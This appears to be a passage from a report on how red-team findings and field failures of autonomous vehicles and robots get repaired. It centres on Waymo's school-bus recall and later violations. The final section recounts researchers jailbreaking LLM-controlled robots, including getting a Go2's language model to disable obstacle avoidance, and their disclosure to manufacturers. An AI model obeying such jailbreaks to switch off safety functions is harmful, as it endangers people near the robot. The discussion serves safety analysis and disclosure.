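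For the current version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists the measures its red team tracked, including collision rates, but gives no results for them. The success rates on the model card show how quickly the model learns to control unfamiliar robots. On one such robot, its success rate was 53.3%, compared with 6.7% for its predecessor. A robot maker deciding whether to use the model could learn from the card how well it adapts, but not how often it hits things or what Google DeepMind changed after the red team's tests.

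The card also recommends that robot makers add a reasoning model to judge whether actions are safe, conventional controllers to prevent collisions, and safety mechanisms in the hardware. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature that stops a robot when a person comes close is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and that the company has not tested its models on every make of robot. A repair to the model may therefore work differently on a robot it has not been tested on.

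Parada describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Parada also refers readers to a separate technical report on safety. Developers can run such a benchmark on every version, as they would a regression test. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* adds that the reasoning model can now watch video for failures partway through a task, which could eventually give robots something like Waymo's critic.

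### What ISO 21448 asks for

ISO 21448 is an international standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the system cannot handle some situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. Under the standard, developers who discover such a hazard work out which weakness caused it and what conditions trigger it, and then estimate the risk. If the risk is unreasonable, they have to reduce it. They can improve the system, restrict where it may operate, or hand control back to a driver in time. They then test the changed system in the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones before deciding whether to release it. After release, they have to keep watching for new hazards and put those through the same process.

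In the standard's terms, a red team moves hazardous scenarios from unknown to known. Identifying them does not by itself change the risk on the road, so the standard also requires the later steps.

Developers still have to decide for themselves what counts as a reasonable risk. In *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023), engineers complained that current standards define dangerous scenarios too generally. One said that the SOTIF standard gives misuse as an example but leaves out others, such as someone hijacking the vehicle. Each company therefore works out its own definition, so two companies could follow the same standard but repair different failures.

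### How engineers turn failures into tests

That study is based on interviews with 13 people at seven companies in Sweden. One interviewee described how a carmaker tests automatic emergency braking. The team collects recordings of hundreds of thousands of kilometres of driving, searches them for situations that trigger a hazardous event, such as braking hard for no reason, and uses those situations as tests. At another company, accident researchers study all accidents involving customers' cars and select scenarios from them.

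A larger survey suggests that most test scenarios start from ordinary driving. For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed developers at ten companies, then sent out 1,978 questionnaires and received 100 complete answers. Asked where their test-track scenarios came from, 80% of respondents named common driving situations and 23% named accident reports.

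Turning an event into a test also took a lot of work. A single cut-in needed 258 lines of code in one widely used scenario format, and two interviewees said that setting up scenarios on a test track often took two weeks to a month. One company had collected videos of accidents but could not convert them into simulator tests automatically. Waymo, however, now says its simulator can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what its car would sense.

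The low response rate limits what the survey can show about the industry. Of the respondents, 54% worked at research institutes. Lou and colleagues also warn that company developers may have held back their most pressing problems because of confidentiality.

### Regression tests

Teams can save scenarios and rerun them on new software. Two of the Swedish interviewees said that developers need a growing catalogue of scenarios and should test every software release against it. A third interviewee said that after each software change, his team does much of its testing by recreating recorded drives in simulation. In the survey by Lou and colleagues, 87% of respondents tested in simulators, and 55% said one reason was that they could replay recordings against a new release.

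A regression test can catch an old failure that comes back, or a repair that breaks something the system used to do well. It will not find previously unknown weaknesses, so it cannot replace attacking the system again. The Swedish interviewees seem to have understood this, since the two who wanted a catalogue also wanted to search for unknown hazards.

Some recordings also stop working as tests once the driving policy changes, because a new version that drives slightly slower may never face the recorded danger. Waymo gives a similar reason for preferring simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

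For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one large carmaker. Many of the company's scenarios were still recordings that engineers could not freely search or modify. Five of the practitioners rated the importance of twelve open questions. They gave 4.2 out of 5 to whether simulations can be trusted, and 3.8 to how to reuse safety evidence after retraining and software updates.

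### Whether they also retrain

The best survey evidence on adversarial training comes from Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*. They sent 5,200 emails, received 206 responses, kept 90, and added ten from a pilot. Of these 100 respondents, 54 had done adversarial testing, and 47 of those 54 used defences such as adversarial training.

This suggests that people who attack their own systems usually also try to defend them. It does not show how often companies do so, because 59% of the sample worked at research institutes. The result also combines several kinds of defence and does not show how many failures respondents fixed. Some practitioners said adversarial training takes a lot of computing power.

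Companies may worry less about attacks than academics do. In the follow-up questions, 26% of responses raised attacks as a concern, and 84% of those came from people doing academic work. It is unclear how many people answered, because Liao and colleagues write that 27 people took part in the follow-up, but the percentages fit 73 responses.

Two Swedish engineers described something close to the retraining experiments. They altered images, for example by rotating them or hiding part of the scene, and used the results to test and improve the networks that recognise objects. Another engineer at the same company warned that searches without realistic sensors find problems only in the later parts of the system, and that fixing those problems might introduce new ones.

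### Research tools and daily work

Engineers seldom use the search methods that dominate the research literature. Very few of the Swedish interviewees had used them to find dangerous scenarios, although all were interested. Their main objection was that a search can produce unrealistic or extremely rare scenarios. Two engineers were sure a search would find many unsafe scenarios, but said these were of little use until someone could explain what they meant.

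Lou and colleagues found a mismatch between what researchers studied and what developers worked on and needed. All ten of their interviewees and 69% of survey respondents worked on driving systems with separate modules, while most of the 42 research papers they reviewed tested end-to-end networks. More respondents (68%) rated help with labelling data as important than any other need, but only one of the 42 papers addressed it.

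Interest in end-to-end systems has since grown. At the carmaker in the 2026 study, the two highest-rated questions were how to test such systems and how to argue that the testing is complete. Song and colleagues searched 1,389 papers and found 17 that addressed these questions. Sixteen were about generating dangerous scenarios, and only one was about completeness.

The practitioners liked many of the methods but preferred those with some guarantee of realism. They valued one that calculates the hardest situations a car should still be able to handle, which resembles the search for solvable failures. They doubted that tiny changes to every pixel correspond to anything a camera would record. They were more interested in a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt, because they had seen clothing colours make a real system miss people. They thought the platform by Geng and colleagues, which turns simulated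 traffic into realistic images, was too complex, but they were interested in its image generator.

The practitioners also saw a use for CoCoMagic, a tool that searches for scenarios in which a new version of a driving system behaves worse than the old one. This is much closer to a re-attack than rerunning stored tests is. But they had only seen a presentation of the tool, so their approval does not show that it works on their cars.

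### Failures that stay in the product

Some failures are never repaired. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents accounts of testing from nine experts at nine companies in six countries. One of them, a system tester in China, reported critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. None of the nine had a general solution. If engineers cannot reproduce a failure, they cannot turn it into a reliable regression test, and a clean run after retraining may only mean that the failure did not happen that time.

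A repair can also change when a team prepares the network for the car. One engineer said that converting and compressing a network for the vehicle's computer may change how it behaves, so teams test it in simulation again. Waymo does something similar when it trains large models and then teaches smaller ones to imitate them. It says the smaller models retain the performance of the large ones, but it does not report how many repairs still work in the smaller models.

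Teams decide when to stop testing partly by judgement. The experts mentioned requirements, mileage targets and certification tests, but two said they also rely on experience when the results are unclear. Song and colleagues report that time, equipment and development schedules can also force teams to accept known limitations. They do not say how often this happens or how serious the accepted failures are.

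The researchers did not observe the companies' testing or inspect their records. Seven of the nine experts they interviewed were people they already knew or had met through earlier projects, and appeals on social media produced no volunteers. Companies that handle failures badly may be the least likely to agree to an interview, so the industry could be leaving more known failures in its products than these interviews suggest.

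## The public record of reported failures and their repairs

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The company describes the defect, how it was discovered and the remedy. For a robotaxi the remedy is usually new software, so a recall doesn't necessarily take any cars off the road. Later incidents can show whether the remedy worked.

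Waymo's recall over school buses is unusually easy to follow, because a school district had cameras on its buses and two federal agencies investigated.

### An update that made cars pass school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus moves. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while the arm was still out.

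Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

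The failure therefore came from an update. Waymo does not say whether the update involved retraining, or why its pre-release tests missed the problem. Testing the two parts separately might not have revealed it, because the courtesy feature did harm only when it received the new predictions. Engineers can search for such failures with differential stress testing, which compares two versions of a system.

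Most of the fleet had the new release by mid-September. The first event Waymo later traced to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo's own monitoring detected it. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus and down its other side, close to children getting off. A phone video of that incident spread online.

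NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of the media coverage. The investigation was based on a single incident, but investigators judged that earlier incidents were likely, noting that the cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

In Austin, the school district's cameras had recorded Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses 12 times by late October, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The district wrote to Waymo on 29 October asking it to fix the problem and pay its fines. The next day, a Waymo safety committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule.

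Waymo says its engineers had already found the cause that month while investigating a rise in such events. Its monitoring may therefore have been enough to prompt the repair, but by then the company had also received tickets and a federal inquiry. Nobody involved credits a red team with finding the fault.

### One repair, often counted as two

Waymo rolled out the repair gradually between 5 and 17 November. It describes the change as ensuring that a car does not prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo does not say whether its engineers added a fixed rule, changed how the planner weighs its options, or retrained a network. The same release included other, unspecified improvements to behaviour around school buses.

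On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. After five more violations, the district's lawyers concluded in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, the latest on 14 November. The rollout finished three days after that, so some or all of the cars in the last five violations may still have had the old software. Those five are therefore poor evidence about whether the repair worked, but they show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

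Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but changed nothing on them, because the remedy was the November update, which they all already had. The district nevertheless listed the update and the recall separately when it complained that violations were continuing. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, wrote of at least two failed attempts to fix the problem, although the recall report describes only one.

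The report also does not account for all the known violations. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the district had counted 19 violations in Austin alone. At least seven of the Austin violations were therefore not among those 12. If they had other causes, even a perfect repair of the fault would not have prevented them.

### Violations after the update

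Cars that certainly had the update also passed buses. On 1 December, a Waymo car drove past a bus in Austin while students were boarding. The bus's red lights had been on for nearly a minute, according to a statement by the district's police chief quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour physical test, and Waymo brought two cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that there were "another two or three violations" after the test. The session could help engineers understand how different buses appear to the car's sensors, but it could not show that failures had become rare. Even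 100 passes without a violation would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 3%.

The later violations recorded by the district were on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Federal investigators list another on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports one on 25 March. The table lists the Austin incidents in chronological order.

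| Period | State of the software | Known violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Before the update | 14 |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installing the update | 5 |
| 18 November to 14 January 2026 | Update on every car | 6 |
| 15 January to 25 March | Update on every car; later changes unknown | At least 1 |
| After March, to 9 November | Further improvements, according to Waymo | No citations, according to Waymo |

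The update clearly did not end the violations, but it is harder to say whether it reduced them. Before the update, the cameras recorded about 1.3 violations a week. If most of those 14 violations came after mid-September, when the faulty release had reached most of the fleet, the rate just before the repair was closer to two a week. Six violations occurred in the eight weeks after the rollout, but schools were closed for roughly three of those weeks, so the rate was about 1.2 per week of term. With so few incidents, and no count of how many Waymo cars met a bus, the update may have cut the rate by around 40% or hardly at all.

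The larger change seems to have come after mid-January. At the earlier rates, there would have been about ten or more violations by late March, but only one is known, though others may have gone unreported. Waymo told Reuters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. That period includes about 20 weeks of school term, in which Austin would have had 20 or more violations if nothing had changed.

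If Waymo's statement is correct, something substantial changed. The November update was probably not the only cause, because violations continued after every car had it. Waymo mentions "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour" but does not describe them. The absence of citations also does not prove that the failures stopped, since a car that illegally passes a bus that has no camera may never get a ticket.

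### The car that stopped and asked

The incident on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, published its preliminary findings on the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

An empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up students on a four-lane street with a central turning lane. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a human who can advise the car remotely, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The remote assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, one of them following the Waymo car.

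In this case, the car behaved correctly until a remote assistant answered its question wrongly. Retraining the car to recognise buses might have helped if it had then been confident enough not to ask, but more direct remedies include improving the assistants' training, the picture they see or the wording of the question. Waymo could also stop a single mistaken answer from overriding a visible stop arm. The NTSB has not said how many of the other violations involved a remote assistant.

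A repair can therefore fix the fault it was meant for while the dangerous behaviour continues for another reason. Engineers need to know whether to correct the old repair or make a new one, but the danger to a child crossing the road is the same in either case.

More than a month earlier, on 3 December, NHTSA had told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain when a remote assistant may let a car go past a stopped bus. It also asked how Waymo had learned of each incident, which software version the car had, what the company had changed since March 2020, and how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. With full answers, investigators could calculate a failure rate for each software version, which they cannot do from the camera counts.

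### What the 2026 recall query can settle

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was on every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will also investigate what caused those later incidents.

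This does not prove that the repair failed, because the period after the update was much longer than the period in which the fault was active. If there had been 20 incidents in the ten weeks before a repair and 21 in the 50 weeks after it, most would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost 80%. A growing fleet would also produce more incidents at the same failure rate.

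The true numbers are not public. NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The query still establishes that the November update did not solve the wider problem, as the Austin dates had already shown.

Waymo should be able to measure the failure rate quickly. In a January statement quoted by Education Week (2026), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, wrote that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. At 3,000 a week, the cars would have 30,000 encounters in ten weeks, a number of physical tests that few red teams could run. If the cars handled all of them safely, the failure rate would be below about one in 10,000.

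In January, Waymo said that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and that it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance than human drivers around school buses. Koopman warns that readers could mistake the second statement for a claim that the cars already do better. The crash figure does not show that they do, since none of the incidents in the recall report led to a collision.

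The school district compared Waymo with human drivers. Waymo received only 24 of the more than 7,000 tickets the district had issued for passing its buses, but about 98% of the people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. It is still a reasonable test of whether the company learned from its mistakes, because the cars share their software and Waymo can change all of them at once.

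### Repairs that restrict where the cars drive

In November, the district had asked Waymo to take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. This simpler remedy would have prevented violations during those hours without anyone having to understand the cause, but Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service a day. Waymo refused and told reporters that its updates had meaningfully improved performance.

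In two later recalls, Waymo did restrict its service while it worked on the software. The first concerned flooded roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The car could evidently detect the water, so the weakness was at least partly in how it responded. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

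Majumdar and colleagues call limits like these targeted deployment. They can protect people immediately, but only if the company can predict where the danger will be. A weather limit does little to prevent accidents when a burst water main floods a road on a dry day. The weakness also remains in the driving system and becomes dangerous again if someone relaxes the limit too early.

The second recall was issued because Waymo's cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA recorded that Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving and promised software to recognise and avoid such zones. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë*, an Albanian news report, dates this recall to June 2026.

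The problem seems to have returned five months later. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets in November after two incidents led California regulators to intervene, according to *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026). Albeu links the California decision to cars entering closed stretches of road.

Whether this shows a failed repair depends on which software the cars had. If they already had the promised update, it did not work in every case, which would be a failure of the software or of the testing behind it. If they did not have it, Waymo had either lifted its operating limit before the repair was ready or drawn the limit too narrowly, which would be a mistake about when it was safe to drive. We cannot tell which happened from an incident count alone, or from Waymo's return to an operating limit.

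### Which failures reach the public record

Waymo's school bus violations in Austin were unusually well documented because all 519 of the city's school buses had cameras. The same behavior in a city without such cameras could have left hardly any trace. The number of known failures therefore depends on how closely the cars are monitored as well as how they drive. If a city installs cameras a month after a repair, recorded violations can rise even if the cars have improved.

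Regulators also choose what to investigate. No child was hit in the incidents covered by the school bus recall, but a car moving past children getting off a bus is alarming and clearly illegal. A car that brakes too hard twice a day might cause more injuries in the long run, but people would probably not share videos of it.

Successful repairs are harder to see than failed ones. If engineers fix a weakness that a red team found before release, the company has no defect on the road to report. If a recall remedy works, journalists have no further incidents to cover. Most cases that people write about for a year are ones in which the first repair did not end the problem. Three Waymo recalls therefore cannot show how often repairs fail.

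Public reports of failures are better evidence than benchmarks about what can go wrong, because they involve a commercial system in ordinary traffic and repairs that had to work alongside remote assistants, maps and operating limits. None of the retraining experiments on driving policies would have revealed that a remote assistant in Michigan could give the wrong answer.

In January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation of the school bus incidents. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the detailed report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo will probably have updated its cars' software several times by then, so the board may end up explaining the failures of a system no longer in use.

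### After the disclosure to robot makers

A red team found the weakness in the jailbroken robots before any accident had exposed it. Robey and colleagues told NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree about their attacks before publishing them in 2024, but they do not report what the companies then changed. The published attack success rates describe the systems before any response.

The companies had different options for repair. NVIDIA could release a hardened version of Dolphins, but anyone who had downloaded the old one could keep using it. On the Jackal, the team had attacked a planner built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so changing the vehicle's motors or wheels would not have helped. Unitree could make the most direct repair by removing the command that let the Go2's language model switch off obstacle avoidance. This would need no retraining and would make some jailbreaks less dangerous, though no less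 likely to succeed.

The best-documented repair is the RoboGuard guardrail, which the researchers developed and tested on a Jackal robot in their own laboratory. Those tests do not show that Clearpath, the Jackal's manufacturer, or its customers adopted the guardrail.

The model behind a robot can also change without the robot's maker doing anything. If OpenAI replaced the model that the Go2 uses, the old attacks might stop working even though Unitree had repaired nothing, and they might work again after the next replacement. Anyone repeating the 2024 attacks would therefore need to record the versions of both the robot's software and the language model.

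NHTSA can demand this kind of information from a carmaker. In its letter to Waymo, the agency asked for the version of the system before and after every relevant change, and warned of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if the company did not answer. The Pennsylvania researchers could tell the robot makers what they had found, but could not require the companies to report how they responded.
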